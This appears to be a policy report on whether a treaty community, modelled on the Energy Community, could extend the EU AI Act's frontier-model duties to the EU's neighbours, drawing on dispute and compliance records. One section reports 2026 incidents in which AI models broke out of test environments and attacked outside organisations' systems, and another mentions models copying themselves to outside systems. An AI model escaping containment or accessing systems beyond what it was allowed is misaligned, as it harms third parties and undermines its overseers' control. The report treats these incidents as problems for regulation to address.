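# Treaty communities as a way to extend frontier AI safety duties to a bloc's neighbours

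## What a treaty community is and which AI duties it might carry

In a treaty community, states outside a bloc agree by treaty to adopt the bloc's law in a sector, with common monitoring and a common procedure for disputes. The European Union is at the centre of two well-known ones. The Energy Community extends EU energy law to nine non-members, which its treaty calls Contracting Parties: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Kosovo, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Serbia and Ukraine. The much broader European Economic Area (EEA) extends EU single market law to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. These three are called the EEA EFTA states because they belong to a small trade group, the European Free Trade Association (EFTA).

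The Union also has a law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, in force since August 2024. Part of it requires developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, to declare, test and secure their models and to report accidents. A treaty community could in principle extend these duties to the Union's neighbours. Nobody seems to have published a plan for one, so the idea has to be judged by the record of existing treaty communities. An obvious objection is that the AI Act already binds foreign companies that sell in the EU.

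### Why a bloc's law stops at its border

International lawyers distinguish making rules about conduct abroad from enforcing them there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice gave states considerable freedom to legislate about events abroad, but held that no state may exercise its power on another's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. So the EU can set rules that a Swiss company must meet before it sells a product in Paris, and can fine the company if it sells there without meeting them. But EU officials cannot search the company's servers in Zurich, and no EU act can oblige the Swiss authorities to do it for them. A state can lift these limits by consent. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates obligations only for states that agree to them, and a state that joins a treaty community agrees in advance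 for a whole field of law.

No such consent is necessary inside the Union. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) points out that an EU regulation binds private companies as well as governments, and that member states don't need to pass their own laws to give it effect. The AI Act is such a regulation. Most other international texts on AI, such as the OECD and UNESCO recommendations, address only governments and have no legal force. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI would bind its parties, and the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Ukraine, Canada and Japan have all signed it, but as of March 2026 no signatory had ratified it.

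A neighbour that wants firmer rules can copy the AI Act into its own law, but nobody outside the country then checks whether officials apply the copy, and it becomes outdated as soon as the EU amends the original.

### The four parts of a treaty community

The core is a body of transferred law. Lawyers call it the acquis: the EU law in force, or the part of it that a treaty extends to non-members. The parties also have to keep it current, and a duty to follow the bloc's later changes as well as the law at the date of signature goes by the name of dynamic alignment. For AI this matters a great deal. The Commission can revise the Act's main computing threshold by delegated act, without a new law. The legislators themselves amended the Act in July 2026, less than two years after it entered into force, through European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A neighbour that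 had signed up to the 2024 text alone would by now be applying superseded law. (The amending regulation bears the label "Text with EEA relevance", which marks it as a candidate for the EEA, though Norway is still waiting for the original Act.)

Someone then has to check that the parties apply the law as well as enact it. The Energy Community's secretariat in Vienna does this for its parties. The EFTA Surveillance Authority supervises the three EFTA states in the EEA, much as the European Commission supervises EU members.

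A treaty community needs a procedure for settling disagreements between its monitoring body and a government. In the EEA a case can end before a court, while in the Energy Community ministers make the final decision. Ministers are probably more reluctant than judges to rule against a neighbour, since their own government may be accused the following year.

The last part is a benefit that non-members get in return. They have no vote on the law they adopt, so few would accept it for nothing, and the benefit is usually access to a market. This looks like the weak part for AI. Foreign developers who follow the Act can already sell their models in the EU, so the EU would have to offer something else.

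Treaty communities are one form of what political scientists call "external governance". *EU Rules beyond EU Borders* (2009), by Sandra Lavenex and Frank Schimmelfennig, distinguishes three ways in which EU rules spread. Under hierarchy, binding law and supervision leave the neighbour little discretion; in networks, officials coordinate as formal equals; and in markets, foreign firms adapt in order to compete. Treaty communities lie towards the hierarchical end, while the AI Act influences foreign developers through the market. The paper also distinguishes between a neighbour choosing an EU rule as the basis for talks, adopting it in law and applying it in practice, so counting the statutes that a treaty community's members have passed measures only adoption.

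In a 2012 article on the EU's neighbourhood, Steven Blockmans and Bart Van Vooren argued for legally binding agreements among many states, one sector at a time, with the Energy Community as the model. At the time, the EU dealt with its eastern and southern neighbours largely through bilateral action plans without legal force. Blockmans and Van Vooren were writing about economic integration, not AI, but they recommended the type of agreement this report considers.

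### The AI Act's duties for frontier models

The relevant duties are in Chapter V of the Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets them out as they stand after July 2026. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" have heavier duties. Under Article 51, a model is in that category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training compute passes 10^25 operations.

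Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would take about 35 days to perform them.

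Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it, so the duty can arise before training ends. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model is exceptional and presents no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. This lets the Commission cover models that reach the same capabilities with less compute.

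Once a model is in the category, Article 55 adds four duties:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
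- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models. According to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a copy of a Commission release, the systemic risks include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI.

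"Without undue delay" is vague, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary document that providers may use to demonstrate compliance, sets firm deadlines. A signatory must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights (its trained parameters) or the model copying itself to an outside system; ten days for a death; and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Act's own definition of a serious incident covers death and harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property and the environment, but does not mention hacking. A model that broke into a company's servers and damaged nothing would therefore fit the Code's five-day category much more clearly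 than the Act's definition.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Articles 88 to 93 give it sole power to supervise providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

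The procedural rules make these powers broad. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), an order for access to a model may cover its source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, as well as every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot monitor the examiners. In urgent cases, it may keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The staff for this work is small, with 40 people working on AI safety according to the headline of Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

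### Foreign developers who sell in the EU

Article 2 applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the company has its seat. The term is broad and covers models offered free of charge. The law firm Freshfields lists the Commission's examples, which include access through a programming interface, a cloud service, a chatbot on a website and a mobile app. Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative established in the Union before it does any of this. The representative keeps the technical documentation available for ten years, answers the AI Office's requests, and must resign and inform the Office if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules.

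A treaty between the EU and Norway would therefore add nothing to the duties of a developer whose frontier model is on sale in Paris, whether the developer is in Oslo or San Francisco. Anyone defending an AI treaty community has to show that it would be useful in some other way.

### What this reach misses

Whether the Act covers a foreign company depends on whether the company sells or otherwise supplies AI in the EU. The Act's definitions refer to making a model available "on the Union market" and putting a system into service for use "in the Union". A developer in Zurich that sold a powerful model only in Asia would appear to have no obligations to the AI Office, unless people in the EU used the model's output.

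It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives a reading, based on Recital 97, under which a provider may place a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not extend to models with systemic risk, so on this reading internal use of a frontier model can fall under the Act. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four arguments for the same conclusion and discusses the objections to each. The Act's geographical wording remains a difficulty, because if all the internal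 use happens in California, it is not obvious that anyone has put anything into service in the Union. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The gap for data centres is different because it exists inside the EU as well as outside it. The Act's compute duties fall on developers. The operator of the data centre hosting the example's 35-day run will usually know which customer is using ten thousand chips for a month, but Chapter V does not require the operator to report it. EU law places other duties on data centres, notably on energy use and cybersecurity, but not this one. On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act as part of a package on technological sovereignty. foxxelabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Machinery Goes Live with Scientific Panel Appointment* presents the package as investment in European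 AI infrastructure to complement the AI Act's regulation. On that description, the package would not make operators answerable for the training runs they host. A treaty community that carried over existing EU law would therefore include no such duty, and negotiators who wanted one would have to write it.

The *Lotus* rule directly restricts inspection abroad. The European Commission's procedural regulation works by ordering the provider to open its systems. A provider with large sales in Europe has good reason to obey, since it could otherwise be fined or excluded from the market. But remote access shows examiners only what the company connects them to. To establish that there is no second cluster, or that the logs of a training run are complete, somebody has to visit the site with the authority of the state where it stands. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised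 an open letter to EU leaders, which complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked for the capacity to check claims about compute and evaluation results.

Some incidents may also go unreported to the AI Office, because under Article 55 the report comes from the provider. Suppose a model built in one non-EU country breaks into a hospital network in another, and the hospital tells its national cybersecurity agency. That agency has no duty to tell the AI Office. Article 78 of the Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality arrangements with it, but does not require anyone to do so. If the provider does not notice the incident or does not report it, the AI Office may learn of it from the press.

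### The agents that left their test environments

Several of these gaps became practical problems in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

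On 9 October the European Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told the panel that the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. In a speech on 14 October she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were under investigation. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

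In November the Commission asked both companies for information again. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. Months after the companies' own disclosures, the regulator with the strongest AI law in the world was still asking the developers for these basic facts.

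Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might open that month or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission's spokesperson had confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Whether the Act covers the incidents is disputed, and its text offers support for both sides. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and all these incidents happened in testing. The definition of a general-purpose model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, described the Act as product legislation, built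 around the moment when something goes on the market. This point is especially relevant to OpenAI because, as Andrš notes, its technical report attributed the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach to a research model that the company used only internally.

On the other side, Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. A model on other companies' servers is certainly in the real world, but the phrase was presumably meant for trials that a developer plans, and nobody planned these incidents. Articles 55 and 52 offer better support. Article 55 names development among the sources of risk that a provider must assess, and under Article 52 notification can fall due during training. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. It seems to have acted on that view already. In May,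 OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to send a report the Act required, which it could not have been required to send if testing were wholly exempt.

The Commission's reading seems more natural for a model that later goes on sale, since otherwise the references to development would have little effect. The reading is much weaker for a model that is never released, and a court may have to decide. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so no treaty with the EU's neighbours would have put inspectors in their buildings, but it could put them in a laboratory or data centre in a neighbouring state that joined. But if the treaty copied the AI Act word for word, it would also copy Article 2(8), and an unreleased model that escaped from a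 test in Oslo would raise the same dispute the Commission now has with OpenAI.

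## The Energy Community: EU energy law, monitoring and disputes in nine non-member states

A treaty community can adapt the bloc's law instead of copying it word for word. In the Energy Community, ministers adapt each EU act before it binds their countries, and they can give some countries longer than others to comply. This power would hardly let them close a gap like the AI Act's research exemption, though, because Article 24 of the Energy Community Treaty says that adaptations take account of the treaty's own institutions and each country's situation. That covers a later deadline or a different authority's name, but probably not a change in what the rule requires.

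The EU and its neighbours in south-eastern Europe signed the Energy Community Treaty in Athens in 2005, and it took effect in 2006. They wanted a common market in gas and electricity, with rules stable enough to attract investment. Bulgaria, Romania and Croatia were among the founders and have since joined the EU, while Moldova, Ukraine and Georgia joined the treaty later. Most of the nine current Contracting Parties hope to join the EU, which would require them to adopt its energy law anyway, so the treaty mainly has them do it sooner. Switzerland is not seeking membership, so it would not have this reason to sign an AI treaty.

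### Who proposes and who votes

The treaty, which the Energy Community (2023) publishes in consolidated form, has three operative parts with different voting rules.

| Part | Content | Where it applies | Who can propose a measure | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title II | EU law on energy, environment, competition and renewables | The Contracting Parties | The European Commission | A majority of votes cast; the EU does not vote |
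| Title III | Joint rules for running gas and electricity networks | The Contracting Parties and eight nearby EU members | Any party or the Secretariat | Two-thirds of votes cast, including the EU's |
| Title IV | A single energy market and help in supply crises | The Contracting Parties and the whole EU | Any party | Unanimity |

Title II is the core of the treaty because it carries over the acquis. Under Article 79, only the Commission can propose measures under Title II, and it can alter or withdraw a proposal at any time before adoption. Each Contracting Party then has one vote. If all nine vote, five can bind the other four to an EU act that those four voted against. The parties cannot amend the Commission's text, but a majority of them can reject it.

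Duties under Title II fall only on the Contracting Parties. That works for a rule on power-station emissions, but less well for anything both sides have to do for each other, such as warning of an attack on the grid. The Energy Community has already had this problem with cybersecurity. In 2024 the ministers asked for the EU's cybersecurity code for cross-border electricity to be ready for adoption by the end of 2026. According to an annual report from the Energy Community (2025), the Secretariat and the Commission had still not agreed on the legal basis by summer 2025, and the Secretariat drafted a text on the assumption that it would be Title III or Title IV. The choice matters because any single government can veto the code under Title IV. A treaty on AI incidents would raise the same question if it required the AI Office and the neighbours to warn each other.

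The ministers also need unanimity to admit a new party or extend the treaty to new fields. They added oil in 2008, and the treaty's definition of energy networks now includes hydrogen and carbon dioxide networks.

### How fast the neighbours follow changes in EU law

Article 5 commits the Energy Community to follow the acquis, but under Article 25 it "may" adopt the EU's later amendments. Dynamic alignment is therefore discretionary. A new EU act binds the neighbours only after the Commission proposes it and the ministers vote for it, and the time this takes varies greatly.

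Electricity law has been among the slowest to reach the Energy Community. The EU adopted its current Electricity Directive and Electricity Regulation in June 2019. Energy Community ministers adopted the directive in November 2021 and the regulation in December 2022, and gave their countries until the end of 2023 to comply, four and a half years after the EU acted. New EU guidelines on cross-border energy infrastructure, adopted in May 2022, reached the Energy Community faster, in December 2023.

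The Energy Community adopted gas storage rules much faster. The EU adopted its own at the end of June 2022, when Russia was cutting supplies, and the Energy Community adopted its version on 30 September. When the EU amended the rules in mid-2025, the Energy Community's ministers followed that December. Adopting an EU law under the treaty can take three months or three and a half years, evidently depending on how much the Commission and the ministers want it. The slower pace would be useless for AI, because neighbours that took as long over the AI Act as they did over the electricity rules would still have been discussing the original Act when the EU amended it.

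Even after adoption, some countries get a long time to comply. Existing power stations in most Contracting Parties have until January 2028 to meet EU limits on industrial emissions. Ukraine has until 2034 to meet the limits for nitrogen oxides.

Governments also resist particular changes on political grounds. In Vienna on 30 November 2026, the ministers discussed whether the Commission should draft a text extending the EU's phase-out of Russian fossil fuels to the Contracting Parties. Bosnia and Herzegovina objected that the EU's political decisions could not automatically apply to countries with different energy needs, according to RTRS's *Ђокић у Бечу на 24. састанку Министарског савјета Енергетске заједнице*. (RTRS is the public broadcaster of Republika Srpska, one of Bosnia's two self-governing entities.) Bosnia could also cite Article 8 of the treaty, which preserves each party's choice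 between energy sources. An AI treaty would probably need a similar clause for defence, and governments would presumably stretch it in the same way.

The parties concluded the treaty for ten years, and the ministers have extended it twice, most recently in 2023, so it now runs until 2036. An extension requires a unanimous vote, but if some parties refuse, the treaty can continue among the rest as long as they make up two-thirds of the total. Any party can leave with six months' notice, so a government could be out of the treaty well before a dispute against it is decided.

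### The Secretariat and its double role

The Secretariat is responsible for monitoring. In 2025 it had 51 staff and about 20 temporary helpers. Under Article 70 its director and staff may not take instructions from any party, but their independence is limited. The ministers appoint the director by simple majority on the Commission's proposal, and at their November 2026 meeting they gave the incumbent, Artur Lorkowski, another five years. The budget needs the agreement of every party. The Secretariat also cannot adopt binding measures itself.

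Much of the Secretariat's work is assistance, such as commenting on draft laws, supplying model clauses, training officials and sending experts. In 2025 it reviewed legislation on electricity emergencies from seven of the nine countries. After Moldova lost its main electricity supplier on 1 January 2025, the Secretariat calculated the extra cost of replacing the supply and set out short-term options for the government. It also manages a fund that buys equipment for Ukraine's damaged energy system. By October 2025 donors had pledged €1.28 billion to the fund, and it had delivered equipment and services worth more than €500 million.

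The office that helps a country draft its laws also brings cases against that country. This is useful because staff who helped write an electricity law know where it falls short. But the office may hesitate to bring a case against a ministry whose cooperation it depends on, and it may be less willing to find fault with a law it helped draft.

### From complaint to suspension

The Energy Community's dispute procedure is largely modelled on the one the European Commission uses against EU member states, except that ministers, rather than a court, make the final decision. The Energy Community describes the procedure in detail on its website.

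1. A company or other private body complains to the Secretariat, or the Secretariat acts on its own initiative, and it registers a case.
2. The Secretariat sends the government an Opening Letter with the suspected breach. The government has two months to comply or defend itself.
3. If the answer is unsatisfactory, a Reasoned Opinion follows, with another two months to put things right.
4. The Secretariat can then submit a Reasoned Request, which asks the Ministerial Council to rule.
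5. An Advisory Committee holds a public hearing and gives an opinion. Senior officials from the parties, meeting as the Permanent High Level Group, hear both sides and put the case on the ministers' agenda.
6. The Ministerial Council decides under Article 91 whether there is a breach. The majority is simple for Title II, two-thirds for Title III and unanimous for Title IV, and the vote of the accused party does not count.

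Another government or the board of national energy regulators can also bring a case. If the Secretariat drops a complaint, the complainant can take it to the senior officials. They can also order interim measures in urgent cases. This is the only part of the procedure that looks fast enough to respond to an AI accident.

Article 94 requires the Energy Community's institutions to interpret terms taken from EU law in line with the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. The ministers give guidance only where the Court has not ruled. If an AI treaty community had a similar clause, and the Court ruled on whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer never releases, the ruling would apply in the community without another vote.

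A finding of breach carries no penalty. To impose one, the ministers have to use Article 92, which applies to a "serious and persistent breach". A party, the Secretariat or the regulators' board can request this without repeating the earlier steps, but the request must propose concrete measures. The ministers can then suspend some of the offender's rights under the treaty, including its vote and its access to meetings or to the treaty's mechanisms. The decision must be unanimous, leaving out only the accused, so one friendly government can block it. Lifting the measures takes only a simple majority.

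### What happened to 34 cases

The most useful statistics come from the Energy Community's list of all cases on which the Advisory Committee had given an opinion by November 2022. The list is four years old but covers more than a decade of disputes. The totals below are counted from its entries.

| Contracting Party | Cases | Marked as rectified | Article 92 proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 8 | 1 | 2, both open |
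| Serbia | 8 | 2 | 3, all open |
| Ukraine | 6 | 1 | 1, closed after compliance |
| North Macedonia | 4 | 2 | 1, closed after compliance |
| Albania | 3 | 1 | None |
| Kosovo | 2 | 0 | None |
| Moldova | 2 | 0 | None |
| Montenegro | 1 | 0 | None |
| Total | 34 | 7 | 7 |

In two of the 34 cases, both against Serbia, the government complied before the ministers ruled, and the Secretariat withdrew its request. Three cases were still waiting for a decision. The ministers had decided the other 29, and the list marks only five of these as rectified. Nine of the 29 decisions dated from 2021 or 2022, so the governments had had little time to comply. All five rectified cases were among the 20 older decisions, a rate of one quarter.

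A quarter is probably too pessimistic. First, the Energy Community "closes" a case when the ministers rule, whether or not the government has complied, and the label "not rectified" seems to stay on the file even if the government complies later. The entries for North Macedonia and Ukraine still have that label for the first stage, although both countries complied at the second. Other governments may also have complied later without anyone updating their entries. Second, the list omits every case that ended before the Advisory Committee saw it, and those were presumably the easy ones. Case numbers for 2021 run to at least 24, but only five cases from that year were on the list by November 2022. Some of the others were still under way and others had perhaps been settled, but the list doesn't show which.

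Ministers have been surprisingly willing to rule against a neighbour. The list includes no case that they dismissed, and they found against eight different countries. They have been more reluctant to impose penalties, and their reluctance also shows in how long cases take. The Secretariat opened an electricity case against Serbia in 2008, the ministers ruled in 2016, and the Article 92 proceedings were still open in 2022.

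The Secretariat handles few new cases for nine countries that must apply dozens of EU acts. Between November 2024 and October 2025 it had preliminary procedures under way in ten cases and issued one Reasoned Opinion. Good compliance is unlikely to be the reason, because the Secretariat's own assessments are mixed. More probably, it prefers to discuss draft laws with ministries.

### Serbia's unsold electricity capacity

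Case ECS-2/21 concerns the border between Serbia and Kosovo, where the two grid operators disagree about how much capacity is available for trade. EU rules require operators to offer traders as much cross-border capacity as the grid can safely carry. The Secretariat submitted its Reasoned Request on 12 July 2024, three years after the case began, and the Advisory Committee gave its opinion on 25 November. The ministers met a few weeks later but did not rule until their next annual meeting, on 18 December 2025. They found Serbia in breach because its grid operator, EMS, and its energy regulator had failed to act (Energy Community, 2025). They required Serbia to comply immediately and report on its progress, and invited the Secretariat to start proceedings under Article 92 if it had not done so by 1 July 2026.

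The breach was EMS's failure to act, but the decision is addressed to the state. The Energy Community's institutions cannot order EMS to offer capacity or fine it for refusing. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission deals directly with the developer and can fine it. A treaty modelled closely on the Energy Community would lose that advantage, because inspectors would have to go through the neighbour's government to reach a developer.

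On the same day, the ministers found Kosovo in breach for not adopting the EU's electricity rules by the end of 2023 (Energy Community, 2025). A parallel decision found the same breach by Ukraine, which was at war (Energy Community, 2025). Both countries had the same July deadline as Serbia. The EU had adopted the rules six and a half years before these decisions and had been applying them for years.

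At the meeting of 30 November 2026, five months after the deadline, Kosovo's economy minister, Artane Rizvanolli, said that Serbia still had not allocated the capacity, which could be as much as 600 megawatts, roughly the output of a large coal-fired unit. She again asked for Article 92 proceedings to begin without delay, according to the Kosovo newspaper Epoka e Re's *Kosova përmbyll kryesimin e Komunitetit të Energjisë për vitin 2026* (2026).

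Bosnia spoke against it. According to RTRS, Republika Srpska reasoned that such questions touch on complicated political relations, and that ministers could not treat them as purely technical or settle them by opening proceedings. This is partly true, since Serbia does not recognise Kosovo as a state and a dispute between their grid operators is also political. But under the treaty, Bosnia can block any sanction against Serbia by itself as long as it has its vote, whether or not its view has merit.

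### The repeated measures against Bosnia and Herzegovina

Bosnia has been subject to Article 92 longer than any other country. The Secretariat registered a case over its gas legislation in 2011, and the ministers found a breach in 2013. In 2015 they suspended some of Bosnia's voting rights and the refund of its delegates' travel costs. Bosnia still did not comply, and in 2020 the ministers adopted another Article 92 decision, covering the gas case and an environmental one. In November 2022 both cases were still open, and Bosnia had not rectified either breach.

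The penalties were small, but larger ones of the same kind probably would not have worked either, because the politicians who could have ended the breach were not the ones who lost a vote in Vienna. Bosnia's two entities hold much of the power over energy, and a national gas law needs some agreement between them. Republika Srpska, one of the two, has its own position on EU energy policy and its own energy minister, who attended the November 2026 meeting.

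Bosnia did comply with one of the eight decisions or requests against it, in a renewable energy case from 2014. Albania and North Macedonia each had a renewable energy case from the same year. The ministers ruled on all three cases in 2015, and all three governments complied. Evidently a ruling without a penalty can be enough when the government has no strong reason to resist.

### What the implementation scores measure

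The Energy Community also grades its members every year. According to its *About the applied methodology*, Secretariat experts collect over 2,000 values from legislation, market data, interviews, country visits and dispute cases, and condense them into 40 indicators for each country. Ten indicators concern markets and integration, 18 decarbonisation, three security of supply, five the environment and four the performance of public authorities. Each runs from 0% to 100% (full implementation), and the country's score is their weighted average. If an indicator does not apply, for example because Kosovo has no gas market, the experts leave it out and may give the others more weight.

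The Energy Community reported that the average score improved only marginally in 2025, with the largest gains in Serbia, Moldova and North Macedonia. The gap between the best and worst performers widened to 48 percentage points. The treaty gives every country the same core law, but after 20 years they apply it very unequally.

The scores are difficult to compare over time because the law keeps growing. A country that applies 60 of 80 rules scores 75%. If the ministers add 20 rules and the country applies five of them, its score drops to 65%, although it now applies more EU law. Something like this happened in 2023, when no country improved its overall score, partly because new rules on renewables, efficiency and climate planning had taken effect at the end of 2022. AI law would change at least as much, so a fall in a neighbour's score would be weak evidence that its supervision had become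 worse.

An average also hides individual failures. Serbia was the best performer in 2023 and among the fastest improvers in 2025, when the ministers found it in breach over the Kosovo border. A country can do well on dozens of indicators and still refuse outright to comply on the one that matters most to its neighbour. Likewise, a country with exemplary AI laws and a well-staffed regulator could score well on AI supervision even if the regulator had never examined the country's one large data centre. The Secretariat calls its assessment a succinct overview and warns readers not to base policy or investment decisions on it.

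### Fines, a court or more help

The usual criticism is that the sanctions are too weak, and the two cases support it. Losing a vote or a seat at meetings does little harm to a government and none to companies. Suspending a country from meetings also cuts its contact with the people who monitor and advise it, and this drawback would be worse for AI. If a treaty community for AI responded to a breach by cutting a state off from its incident reports, the other members would no longer know what was happening in that state's laboratories just when they had most reason to worry about them.

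Fines are one alternative, since the Court of Justice can fine EU members that ignore its judgments. The ministers could add fines to the treaty, because Article 100 lets them amend the title on disputes. But this too takes unanimity, and governments with open cases have no interest in voting for it. Fines also may not suit every breach. Ukraine was late with its electricity laws while the Secretariat was raising money to repair its power stations, and it would have been absurd to take some of that money back as a penalty. For countries that rely on European money, it is simpler for the EU to attach conditions to its aid. The Energy Community itself drew a connection in 2024 between its objectives and the EU's funds for the Western Balkans and Ukraine. Aid conditions would not put the same pressure on richer neighbours with AI companies.

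A court could rule on breaches without political involvement and without waiting for an annual meeting. The EFTA Court has that role in the European Economic Area. A similar court would make the Energy Community's rulings faster and more consistent, and Serbia might have had its ruling a year earlier. But most of the unresolved cases on the 2022 list already had a ruling that carried no consequences, and a court without the power to impose any would have changed little. Giving jurisdiction to the Court of Justice of the EU would be even harder, because the clause on its case law is in Title VIII, outside the part of the treaty that the ministers can amend.

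The case for pressure and assistance is stronger than the sanctions record suggests. In early 2025 Ukraine fell behind schedule in filling its gas stores, and the Secretariat intervened. From May onwards Ukraine and Serbia, the only Contracting Parties with storage facilities, met their targets at every check that year. The targets were numerical, the Secretariat could measure compliance within weeks, and both governments wanted gas for the winter. The Energy Community also attributes much of the delay in climate reporting to a shortage of trained officials, which can be fixed with training but not with fines.

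Help of this kind fails when a government understands the rule but does not want to apply it, as in the dispute over the Kosovo border. With AI, a small country that hosts a data centre but has nobody who can evaluate a frontier model would probably welcome a secretariat's experts. A country protecting its only successful AI developer would behave more like Serbia, which would again raise the question of sanctions. Directing penalties at the developer, as the AI Act does, might partly solve this, because ministers would not have to be persuaded to punish a fellow member. Some authority would then need legal power over companies in the neighbouring state, which the Energy Community's Secretariat does not have.

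## Electricity market access as the reward for compliance

Penalties in the Energy Community need the votes of other governments, but a reward can be withheld until a country complies. In electricity, the reward is access to the EU's common wholesale market. Since 2022, a country has had to adopt a fixed set of EU laws before it can join, and the Secretariat and the European Commission check that it has done so. Electricity is therefore a good test of whether market access makes neighbours comply.

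### How two coupled markets trade

Two hypothetical price zones, North and South, trade electricity for one hour. Without trade, the price would be €50 per megawatt-hour in North and €90 in South. Every 50 megawatts sent from North to South raises the price in North by €1 and lowers it in South by €1. The line between them can carry 500 megawatts, and when it is full, the price is €60 in North and €80 in South.

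The trade saves money because cheap power stations in North replace expensive ones in South. The first megawatt-hour saves €40 and the last €20, so 500 of them save €15,000. The grid operators collect €10,000 of this, which is the remaining price gap of €20 on every megawatt-hour. With a line of 1,000 megawatts, the price would be €70 in both zones and the grid operators would collect nothing.

If the zones are not coupled, traders must first buy the right to use the line, then buy power on one side and sell it on the other, guessing both prices in advance. If their guesses lead them to use only 200 megawatts, the prices settle at €54 and €86 and the saving drops to €7,200, less than half of what was possible.

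Market coupling removes the guessing. Power exchanges on both sides of a border pool their bids and offers, grid operators report how much each line can carry, and one algorithm calculates the prices and flows together. The EU uses market coupling for next-day trades and for trades closer to delivery.

Coupling electricity markets requires common rules, because a grid operator that reports too little capacity changes prices in the next country, and an exchange that fails to settle its trades leaves its partners to cover the loss. The EU therefore has a practical reason to insist on its own law here, apart from any wish to export it.

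### The Electricity Integration Package

On 15 December 2022 the ministers completed the Electricity Integration Package, in which the Energy Community lists nine EU acts. Four are general laws: the Electricity Directive, the Electricity Regulation, a regulation on preparing for supply crises, and the regulation on ACER, the EU's Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators. The other five are technical codes. Two govern the allocation of cross-border capacity, one long in advance and one for daily trading. The other three cover balancing supply and demand, operating the grid, and restoring it after a blackout.

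Title II duties fall only on the Contracting Parties. They would not have been enough, because a Serbian grid operator cannot share capacity with a Hungarian one if only the Serbian side has to cooperate. Treaty amendments would have solved this but were still pending. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2022) describes the alternative, a separate act on regional market integration that is binding on both the EU and the Contracting Parties and could give cross-border tasks to ACER and to ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Slides by the Energy Community Secretariat (2023) summarise the principle as reciprocal rights and obligations, with the package also binding on the neighbouring EU members.

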